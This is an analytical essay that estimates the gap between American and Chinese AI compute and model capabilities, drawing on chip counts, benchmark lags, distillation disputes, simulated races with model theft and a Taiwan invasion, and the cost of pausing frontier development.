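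None of the three counts would list chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as Chinese. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the ownership data list them under their owner and the customs data list them under Malaysia. Some chips that Chinese companies use may count as American by location because, according to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

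Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the compute installed in the US with everything available to Chinese firms, including chips they rent. It estimates that strictly enforcing rules against smuggling and remote access, and ending licences for Nvidia's H200 chip, would raise the ratio in 2027 from six to 12. If American compute is the same in both cases, Chinese firms would otherwise get about half of their compute from smuggled chips, remote access and licensed H200s. Washington could therefore change the ratio within a year by enforcing its rules, much faster than China could by building factories.

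In Rhodium Group's scenarios, Chinese production matters more by 2030. With strict enforcement, the ratio rises to 17 if China's chip industry expands slowly but falls to five if it expands quickly. If Washington instead lets Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers, the ratio peaks at seven in 2027 and falls to five or three.

The rules on remote access that took effect in November have already had some effect. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist that month. Nanos and colleagues write that Southeast Asian data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

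### H200 sales

The H200 could have changed China's position more than any other legal import. In December 2025 McGuire calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would provide more compute than China could make in any year before 2028 or 2029, even on assumptions favourable to Chinese industry. Three million H200s equal three million H100e, well above the total in China at the end of 2025. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance could have had 750,000 each, nearly three times the capacity of the largest data centre then operating.

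Chinese companies planned to buy far fewer. BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* reports that they were preparing orders of up to $14 billion for 2026. At $25,000 each, the price of the H100s in two of Epoch AI's smuggling cases, that would buy 560,000 H200s, less than a fifth of McGuire's number. The terms of sale also made the chips more expensive. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a 25% tariff on advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere.

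Beijing was the larger obstacle. It told customs officers to block the H200 and warned technology companies not to buy it, and by September Chinese buyers were avoiding American chips even where licences existed, according to Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*. McGuire had said China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That explanation looks weaker now that Washington has offered a much better chip and Beijing has restricted it too.

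In early December 2026 the licences were still in force, but Nvidia had stopped shipping. In the last quarter before it stopped, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips, which would be about 100,000 H200s at $25,000 each. Even if Beijing released the 600,000 stored in Hong Kong, the combined total would be less than 25% of the three million in McGuire's calculation.

### Horinger and the largest data centres

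Satellite images provide a partial check on the national counts. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centres in China. They identified the cooling units at each building, estimated how much heat the units could remove and worked out how much computing equipment the buildings could power. They left out one zone because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers.

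Four buildings appeared suitable for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Blurred fan blades on the cooling towers indicated that three were already running. Cottier and Bye assumed that each contained the chips Huawei had been selling four months earlier, which gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these chips provide 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

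This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 must therefore have about 1.15 million H100e, nearly the total capacity of all the chips China had made or legally imported by the end of 2025. Horinger is growing slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 104,000 H100e by late December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028, when a building designed for 100,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips should open.

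But Horinger is probably not China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, with about 123,000 H100e. Colossus 2 has about nine times the capacity of this campus and 14 times that of Horinger. Epoch AI expects the VNET site to reach 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027. Hart also reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in the same region. These would provide about 80,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has now.

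The two Inner Mongolian sites would together need about 270,000 Ascend 910Cs, nearly 30% of the number Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold by March 2026. That share is plausible for two of the country's largest sites. The total is harder to reconcile with the US Commerce Department's 2025 claim that China would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. However, Cottier and Bye used Huawei's estimated sales to decide which chips were in the buildings, so the comparison with those sales is not a fully independent check.

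### The compute ratio and its trend

Epoch AI's figures imply that the US had about 15 million H100e at the end of 2025 and China had nearly 1.9 million, including smuggled chips. The compute ratio was therefore about eight, or ten at the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling and five at the high end. Counting the lower estimate of rented compute as Chinese instead of American reduces the central estimate of eight to about six, and renting could reduce it further.

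The ratio was probably already rising in 2025, though smuggling slowed the rise. Subtracting Huawei's 910Cs and the smuggled chips of 2025 gives China 640,000–860,000 H100e at the end of 2024, depending on how many H20s arrived in 2025. That was 10–13% of the world total, compared with 9% a year later. The fall in China's share would be steeper without the smuggled chips, because China's stock of them roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock of compute tripled.

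The American lead has grown faster in 2026. According to Yam News, the US acquired 78% of the world's new AI compute in the first half of the year, compared with 72% since 2022. If it acquired 78% of the roughly 35 million new H100e for the full year, its stock would reach 42 million by the end of 2026, 2.8 times its level a year earlier. China would have about 3.5 million if its own designers add 1.1 million, licensed imports add 100,000 and smugglers bring in as much as in 2025. That would be 1.9 times its level a year earlier, far below the fivefold growth in the opening example.

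These totals imply a ratio of about 12 at the end of 2026. The ratio would be about 14 with no smuggling in 2026, and between 10 and 11 with twice as much as in 2025. The customs data give China a larger share than this calculation does, which implies a lower ratio, perhaps 9. Smaller Chinese chip designers or undetected smuggling could explain the difference. If China had received three million H200s, the ratio would have fallen to between 6 and 7. Instead, China's compute lag, excluding rented chips, has probably grown from about 21 months to 27 in a year.

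## How far Chinese models trail American ones

China trails the United States by more than two years in AI chips, but by only two to eight months in tests of AI models. The lag in models is in one way easier to measure than the compute ratio, because anyone can download and test most of the leading Chinese models. But the estimate depends heavily on the choice of tests and dates.

### Epoch AI's index

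The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard sets of questions or tasks, into a single number. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. To measure the lag in months, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score on a given day and finds the last day when the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. It then averages the gap between the two dates over every day for which it has scores from both countries.

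Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was more than eight months old.

The margins of error are wide enough to move these figures by months. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 and o3 scored 146.8, but each score could be off by two or three points. If Qwen3 had matched o3, the gap at the end of 2025 would have been about six months. Points are also hard to compare between versions of the index. Epoch AI once put the difference between o3 and GPT-5 at around seven points, but in the data to December 2025 it is about three.

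Epoch AI reports that open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. This is a reasonable stand-in for the Chinese lag, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. It is less clear that the lag has shrunk, since Epoch AI's earlier estimate for open-weight models was three months.

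### Tests by the US and British governments

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models using a method that assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts ability on a scale where a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task.

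In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 has 14 times the odds of solving a given task. It would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a somewhat shorter lag for that model, which the Beijing company released in June. It was similar to a six-month-old OpenAI model overall and to a four-month-old Anthropic model at cyberattacks.

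Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of website coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed that it was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never turned one into an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the best American models 28.5.

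Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. Britain's AISI reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model, whose weights came out in November, roughly matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It thinks the gap has broadly held since then.

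*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate of the gap, 64 days. That is the time between Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's publication of the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Measure | Models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese model each day | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
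| Epoch AI's index, 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, cyberattacks, July 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4–7 |
| Raschka, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 |

All the 2026 figures are well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks tighter policy could secure.

### How tests and dates change the answer

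A model's measured lag can vary by six months depending on the benchmarks used. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind on CAISI's tests but about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. It was 2.2 months behind on Artificial Analysis's main index, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by eight to ten months on those with private questions, but by four to six months on those with public questions.

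Public test questions can leak into a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to well-known tests. Many public tests are also too easy to separate the best models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96–97% on CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%. On an unpublished test of translating software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. SemiAnalysis deals with easy tests by using different benchmarks for each period. In its comparison, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o.

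CAISI could also be biased, since it belongs to the department that runs the export controls. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and ran DeepSeek's model with the developer's recommended settings. Its longer estimate of the lag is probably closer to the difference users would notice on unfamiliar work.

The choice of dates affects the measured lag almost as much. Raschka dates a model from the day its weights become public, but Moonshot had offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service 11 days earlier. Using that earlier date gives a lag of 53 days. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model available, the lag had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI's daily average includes the wait between releases, so it tends to be longer than a lag measured on release day.

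Unreleased models could make the true lag longer than any of these figures. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold finished models back three months longer than Chinese companies do, the measured lag is three months too short. In a race to transformative AI, the date a developer can first use a system internally matters more than the date it starts selling access.

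### Why the compute ratio predicts a longer lag

According to the ownership data, the ratio of American to Chinese compute was as high as 14 at the end of 2025. If American compute grows 3.4-fold a year, a ratio of 14 is a lag of ln 14 / ln 3.4 = 2.16 years, or about 26 months. Counting smuggled chips reduces the ratio to about eight, which is still a lag of about 20 months. A seven-month lag corresponds to a ratio of only two, so if the ratio is 14, Chinese developers must somehow be making up for a sevenfold shortage of compute.

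#### Divided compute

Many American companies share the country's compute, and they use much of it to serve customers. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, only about 12% of the American total. Chinese developers and cloud companies also divide their chips. A Chinese company would have needed 870,000 H100e to have half as much compute as OpenAI. That is nearly half of all the chips in China, including smuggled ones, and only a national project could plausibly have gathered that many.

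Epoch AI's figures for individual models also suggest that divided compute explains little. Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025. OpenAI may have used 16 times as many for GPT-5, though that estimate is speculative. The ratio between single models can therefore be as large as the ratio between the countries. Chinese developers can save chips by publishing a model's weights, which lets other companies run it on their own hardware.

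#### Better methods, and their spread

Developers can improve models substantially without using more training compute. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, and its V3.2-Exp, from September, scored 144.7. This 5.4-point gain is more than a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, yet Epoch AI estimates that V3.2-Exp took slightly less training compute than R1. These estimates leave out the experiments that led to the final version, so they understate the compute used to achieve the improvement.

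R1 also shows how quickly methods spread. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length before answering made it much better at hard problems. DeepSeek published its own version of the method four months later. R1 scored slightly higher than Grok 3, which the American company xAI trained with nearly 90 times as much compute and released the month after R1.

If both countries have the same methods, the follower can apply today's methods to the amount of compute the leader had in the past. This shortens the capability lag to ln R / ln(gL × a), where R is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, gL is the yearly growth factor of the leader's compute, and a is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed each year. With the image-classifier value of a = 2.5, a ratio of 14 gives a lag of 15 months, compared with 26 months without better methods,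 but this is still twice the measured average lag.

#### Copying from American models

Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, could account for the rest, since Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute needed several-fold. The table shows how savings of that size would affect the lag.

| Assumption | Lag at a compute ratio of 14 |
|---|---|
| Compute alone | 26 months |
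| Shared methods that improve 2.5-fold a year | 15 months |
| Shared methods and a threefold saving from distillation | 9 months |
| Shared methods and a fivefold saving from distillation | 6 months |

The measured average of seven months falls between the last two rows, so the explanation could account for a lag of that size, but it may still be wrong. The rate for image classifiers may be wrong for language models, and the savings from distillation are guesses.

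How much Chinese developers rely on distillation is disputed. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Moonshot denies this explains Kimi K3's improvement and credits its own changes to the model's architecture. Chinese developers released no major models for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, which many people took as a sign that they had depended on it. 佘 considers Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, a counterexample. But the release does not settle the matter, because Moonshot could have used outputs collected before the defences changed.

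The Decoder also links the accusation to K3's poor results at cyberattacks. American companies try to stop their models from helping with such attacks, so a developer that relied on distillation might find little to copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro's stronger results three months later make this explanation less convincing, unless Moonshot found another source of training data.

### Whether the lag will stay short

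The best reason to expect a longer lag is that developers also need compute for the experiments that produce better methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the gains from better algorithms. Finding those gains takes researchers and compute, and in Cotra's simple model the two are about equally important, so the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each.

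With the same researchers and a fourteenth of the compute, a Chinese developer would find improvements at about 27% of its rival's pace. The disadvantage grows as AI takes over research work, because that work then requires chips too. If AI did all the research and each side had AI labor in proportion to its compute, the Chinese developer would work at 7% of its rival's pace.

The counterargument is that the follower doesn't have to make the discoveries. As the frontier advances, it becomes cheaper to reach any earlier point, because methods have improved and stronger American models provide better outputs to train on. Having a lot of chips also isn't enough to reach the frontier. Amazon owns more AI compute than all Chinese companies combined, but Raschka found that Amazon's best open-weight model was six months behind the frontier when it came out on 1 December, about three months further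 behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro was at that point.

The record so far favours the reply. The compute ratio probably rose in both 2025 and 2026, but the capability lag did not clearly lengthen. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* found that the lag of open-weight models, averaged over 18 benchmarks, was flat at just under five months. Dborin got the date in the title by extrapolating a narrowing gap on Artificial Analysis's index to zero. On that date, the best open-weight model was three months behind on the company's newer index.

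Data in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) could support a similar prediction, though not a reliable one. The data come from tests by METR, an American organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, judged by how long they take a human expert. Open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed models, but the length of the tasks they could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in less than a year. With small changes in either trend, however, they would no longer catch up, and a developer that depends on copying cannot overtake the models it copies.

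American companies could also make copying harder by publishing less and keeping their best models to themselves. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, and argues that the long-term gap depends on which companies earn enough revenue to keep investing.

#### A constant lag when progress speeds up

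The difference in ability implied by a lag in months depends on how fast the leader is improving. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length of the tasks that AI can complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has since grown about tenfold a year. A model seven months behind the leader could handle tasks about half as long as the leader's at the older rate, but only about a quarter as long at the newer one.

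METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, improvement is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

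Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing it as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are a sign that Anthropic thinks some of its methods have not yet spread.

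If all the leading American developers were progressing at Anthropic's rate, a four-month lag would now cover as much progress as 7.6 months did before October 2025 (six to 11 months across the confidence interval). But METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier rate when it includes models from other companies. That figure may be more suitable here, because the capability lag compares Chinese models with the best American model from any company. A four-month lag would then cover about as much progress as 5.6 months did before October 2025.

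Chinese developers should get a similar boost to their research once they have models as good as those Anthropic uses now. Based on the measured lags, that could take only a few months, plus however long Anthropic has kept its internal models unreleased. They would then need enough chips to run many copies of the models as research assistants, and the compute ratio matters more for this than the capability lag.

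## Simulated races, supply shocks and pauses

The formulas for the compute lag and the arrival gap assume that compute grows smoothly. In simulated races, developers can merge, steal a rival's model or lose their chip supply, and AI systems can speed up the research that produces their successors. Each of these events lengthens or shortens the lead.

### The race in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a single scenario in detail. According to a note added to its website in November 2025, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published the scenario, but their median dates were somewhat later.

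In the scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and China has 12% of the world's AI compute. The Chinese government then starts merging the country's AI developers into a group led by DeepCent, which soon has almost half of China's AI compute and gets more than 80% of its new chips. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. By then, DeepCent's main site has 2 million H100e. OpenBrain has twice as much compute as DeepCent, and the other American companies together have five times as much.

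The AI Futures Project bases this race on its expectation that China will gather 10% of the world's compute in one project, while the leading American company has 15–20%. China then trails by three to six months through 2028.

Compute alone implies a longer lead. The leading project has 1.5 to 2 times DeepCent's compute. If both grow 2.25-fold a year, the rate Dean projects for the world's stock of compute, DeepCent is about six to ten months behind (ln 1.5 / ln 2.25 to ln 2 / ln 2.25 years). Fivefold annual growth at DeepCent would reduce this to three to five months, but a project that already has two-thirds of China's compute can't grow that fast for long.

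The theft could explain the difference. Suppose it puts DeepCent level with OpenBrain in February 2027, but DeepCent has half as much compute. DeepCent then falls behind again, reaching OpenBrain's November level between five and six months late if progress is proportional to compute, or three months late if progress depends on the square root of compute. If OpenBrain has 1.5 times as much compute as DeepCent instead of twice as much, the delays are three months and just under two months.

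A later theft would leave less time for the lead to grow back. If China stole the model in August, the gap in November would be only one to two and a half months at a ratio of two. In the scenario, China's leaders expect only one theft to succeed, so they have to decide whether to take Agent-1 or wait for something better.

Faster research could also shorten the lead. In the scenario, Agent-3 makes algorithms improve four times as fast, which roughly doubles the overall rate of progress because half of progress comes from more compute. If DeepCent had an equally good research assistant while catching up, it could make six to ten months of progress in three to five months.

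The actual chip counts are less favourable to China than those in the scenario. China will have about 3.5 million H100e at the end of 2026, about 6% of the compute sold worldwide. If one Chinese project had two-thirds of that, it would have 2.3 million H100e. OpenAI will have about 7 million if its compute grows fourfold this year. OpenAI would then have three times as much compute as the Chinese project, a gap of about 16 months at 2.25-fold annual growth, without counting any theft or copying.

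### Whether more researchers could make up for fewer chips

China has four times America's population and awards twice as many doctorates in science and engineering. The AI Futures Project doubts that this would let China overtake the United States. America recruits talented immigrants, and new methods spread between countries through published papers, job changes and espionage. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so adding people without adding compute brings diminishing returns.

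Its estimate of those returns comes from a model of AI doing AI research. In that model, if AI multiplied the number of researchers by 1,000, each as good as the best human, progress would be only 25 times as fast. The group concludes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would hardly matter. It adds that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour, which suggests the company also considers compute the scarcer input.

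The model's figures don't fully support this conclusion. If a thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress 25 times as fast, then speed grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers would make progress 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling it would make progress 1.9 times as fast. Those gains are small compared with 25-fold, but they are large enough to offset a rival's twofold advantage in compute if progress also depends on the square root of compute.

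The argument is stronger with the real compute ratio. Under the same assumptions, a country with four times the researchers and a twelfth of the compute would work at about 55% of its rival's speed. Its advantage in researchers would also lose most of its value once AI systems did the research, because those systems need chips.

### A simulated invasion of Taiwan

StanislavKrym's *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* simulates this race with an invasion of Taiwan in March or November 2026. Both dates have passed without an invasion, so the simulation is useful only as a model of how the different events interact.

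The simulation starts from the figures in the earlier example, where OpenBrain has 8.9 times DeepCent's compute and, without an invasion, DeepCent catches up in January 2031. Each month, the code adds to each company's total progress and then adds new chips to its compute. Monthly progress is proportional to compute in one version and to the square root of compute in the other. The square root represents a period when people still do much of the research and more chips bring diminishing returns.

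Three events change the race:

- In May 2026 DeepCent merges with other Chinese developers, which multiplies its compute and its supply of new chips by 2.5.
- When China invades, OpenBrain takes over its American rivals' chips and its compute also rises 2.5-fold. But the supply of new chips to American companies falls by a factor of 12 to 18, from more than 90% of the former world market to 5–7.5%.
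- In January 2027 China steals Agent-2, and DeepCent's total progress jumps to OpenBrain's level.

For the square-root version, the post gives American leads of three months after a March invasion and eight months after a November invasion. Stepping through the published code with an 18-fold cut instead gives DeepCent a lead of about three weeks in the March case and OpenBrain a lead of about three months in the November case. With a 12-fold cut, the March race is almost a tie. The post's figures are closer to what the code gives if DeepCent never merges.

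| Change to the published code (18-fold cut) | First to arrive after a March invasion | First to arrive after a November invasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | DeepCent, by 0.7 months | OpenBrain, by 2.9 months |
| DeepCent does not merge | OpenBrain, by 3.6 | OpenBrain, by 7.3 |
| OpenBrain does not merge | DeepCent, by 9.2 | DeepCent, by 3.3 |
| China does not steal Agent-2 | OpenBrain, by 3.3 | OpenBrain, by 6.3 |
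| The invasion also halves DeepCent's supply | OpenBrain, by 2.0 | OpenBrain, by 4.9 |

The American merger matters most. With it, OpenBrain reaches the target in mid-November 2027 after a November invasion, earlier than the early January 2028 date with no invasion. The invasion helps OpenBrain only because, in the model, Washington wouldn't merge the companies without one. A peacetime merger would give OpenBrain the extra compute without the loss of supply.

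The size of the American merger is cautious compared with *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the other American companies together have 2.5 times as much compute as OpenBrain in February 2027, so merging them all with OpenBrain would multiply its compute by 3.5.

If progress is proportional to compute, DeepCent's total progress catches up with OpenBrain's 41 months after May 2025 in the November invasion scenario and 37 months after in the March one, according to the post. The code gives 41 and 36 months if China never steals the model, but 39 and 30 if it does. OpenBrain leads until DeepCent catches up and trails afterwards, so the winner depends on how much compute transformative AI needs.

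#### Does the merger count the same chips twice?

DeepCent's fivefold growth already relies on a rising share of China's chips, so adding a merger might count the same concentration twice. Converting the simulated compute into chips is one way to check. If the chips run at 40% of their rated speed, as Dean assumes, DeepCent has about 340,000 H100e just before the merger, 860,000 just after it and 12 million at the end of 2027.

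Dean also projects that all Chinese development of general-purpose AI will use about 12 million H100e at that date, or 90% of China's compute. The merger and the fivefold growth therefore match the inputs to *AI 2027* until the end of 2027, when the race is nearly over. After that, DeepCent would need more chips than China has.

The simulation gives DeepCent too many chips well before then, judging by China's actual stock. If that stock of 3.5 million H100e grows 1.9-fold again in 2027, China will have 6.7 million, little more than half of what the model gives one company. DeepCent's chip count would fit that total if it grew threefold a year after the merger. With this change, OpenBrain arrives 2.6 months before DeepCent if the invasion happens in March, and 6.4 months before it if the invasion happens in November.

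### Which country depends more on Taiwan

The simulation cuts America's chip supply by more than 90% and leaves China's unchanged. In October 2026, however, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Its study modelled both a disruption in Taiwan and a separation of the two countries' supply chains. It traced chips through the economy using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

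The two results differ mainly because they cover different chips. Epoch AI's figure covers semiconductors throughout the economy, including those in phones, cars and machinery, and China manufactures far more of these goods than the US does. The simulation covers only the most advanced AI chips, which American companies buy in much larger numbers. A country can therefore be more exposed overall and still lose a smaller share of its new AI compute.

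Estimates of the total economic damage also suggest that China has more to lose. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of its output. China's output would fall by 11% and America's by 6.6%.

American AI developers have few alternatives to Taiwan for chips. The consultancy Chmura reports that 94% of American imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia makes, came from Taiwan as of January 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that a conflict would threaten the future of the American AI industry. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which US officials and companies that rely on chips considered a scenario where China tries to unify with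 Taiwan. The participants found no good short-term responses to the loss of supply.

The simulation is still unrealistic in leaving China's supply untouched. Smuggled and licensed foreign chips make up about a third of the compute China is expected to gain in 2026, and nearly all of them come from Taiwan. China would lose most of this supply in a war. Huawei could keep using its stockpile of foreign memory, but new shipments from South Korea might stop. Halving DeepCent's supply turns its narrow win after a March invasion into a two-month American lead.

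#### What a large stock is worth after a supply shock

A country with a large stock of chips can keep using them after new supplies stop. At the end of 2026, the United States will have about 42 million H100e, 12 times China's stock. If war reduced American supply to 5–7.5% of this year's world production, the country would still gain 1.8–2.6 million H100e a year. That is more than the roughly 1.1 million H100e that Chinese designers will produce this year, some of it with foreign parts.

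If both countries kept adding chips at those rates for two years, the US-to-China ratio would fall from 12 to about eight. But China's compute lag would rise from 27 months to nearly four years, since it would then have roughly as much compute as the United States had in early 2025. The lag would grow despite the falling ratio because the shock would slow growth on both sides. Much faster Chinese production could change this, but that is unlikely before 2029, according to the memory forecasts.

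This calculation assumes that the war leaves data centres and power supplies intact. A commenter on the forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* argues that the compute forecast in *AI 2027* should be revised, because losing Taiwan could leave the US and China with about the same compute, and neither would have a lead that gave it time to fix misaligned AI. Another commenter replies that a war would also end trade between the two countries, and that cyberattacks or strikes on power grids could greatly delay both AI projects. In that case, a forecast based only on chips would put transformative AI too early for both countries.

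### How long a leader can pause

If a leader stops completely, including buying chips, the follower catches up after the arrival gap, ln R / ln gF, where R is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's and gF is the follower's annual growth factor. In the example where OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4-fold a year and the follower's grows fivefold, OpenBrain could stop for nine months in November 2027 before the follower caught up. It could still stop for 90 days until about the end of 2029. With the current US-to-Chinese compute ratio of 12 and Chinese compute growing 1.9-fold a year, the US could stop for nearly four years.

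Measured differences between models give much shorter limits.

| Estimate of the lead | Lead | After 60 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 4 days | Follower ahead by 26 days |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models in 2026 | 4 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | 3–6 months | 1–4 months | 0–3 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 6 months | 5 months |

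The last two columns assume that the follower keeps improving at its old pace. A follower that relies on copying would probably slow down, because the leader would produce nothing new to copy. If the leader kept buying chips during the pause, it would also restart with more compute: 35% more after 90 days at 3.4-fold growth. The measured lags are therefore a better guide to when a follower could catch up than to whether it could stay ahead.

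An American company that paused alone would also have to consider its American rivals. *AI 2027* puts them three to nine months behind OpenBrain, while AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* puts OpenBrain about a month ahead. If OpenBrain paused for 90 days in the second scenario, it would lose its lead to American rivals before DeepCent, which is more than six months behind, caught up.

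#### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legal requirement that frontier developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would avoid the problem of one company pausing alone. He opposes a general pause.

Such a wait costs less than a full stop because the company can continue its research with the older model. If research would run at speed m with the new model and runs at speed n with the old one, a wait of w days delays the company by:

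**delay = w × (1 − n/m)**

In *AI 2027*, Agent-1 eventually doubles the pace of algorithmic progress and Agent-2 triples it. Waiting 60 to 90 days before using Agent-2 would therefore delay algorithmic progress by 20 to 30 days. The delay is longer when each model is a bigger improvement on the last. Dean projects that AI will make research 4 times as fast in the first quarter of 2027, 10 times as fast in the second and 50 times as fast in the third. The same wait would delay research by 36 to 54 days if it held back the increase from 4 to 10 times, and by 48 to 72 days if it held back the increase from 10 to 50 times.

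Together, the three waits would delay OpenBrain by about three and a half to five months, which is most or all of its lead over DeepCent. One wait seems short enough to keep the US ahead on most estimates of its lead, but a rule that applied to every new model during very fast progress might use up that lead. DeepCent would also lose time if it depended on stealing or copying the delayed models.

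The waits might also be too short for their purpose. StanislavKrym notes that very capable systems appear in November 2027 in one ending of *AI 2027*, while a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe to use) is ready only between December 2027 and June 2028. The wait would be one to seven months, so a leader with a three-month advantage could wait for the safety case only if it arrived early in that period.

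#### The cost of safety rules

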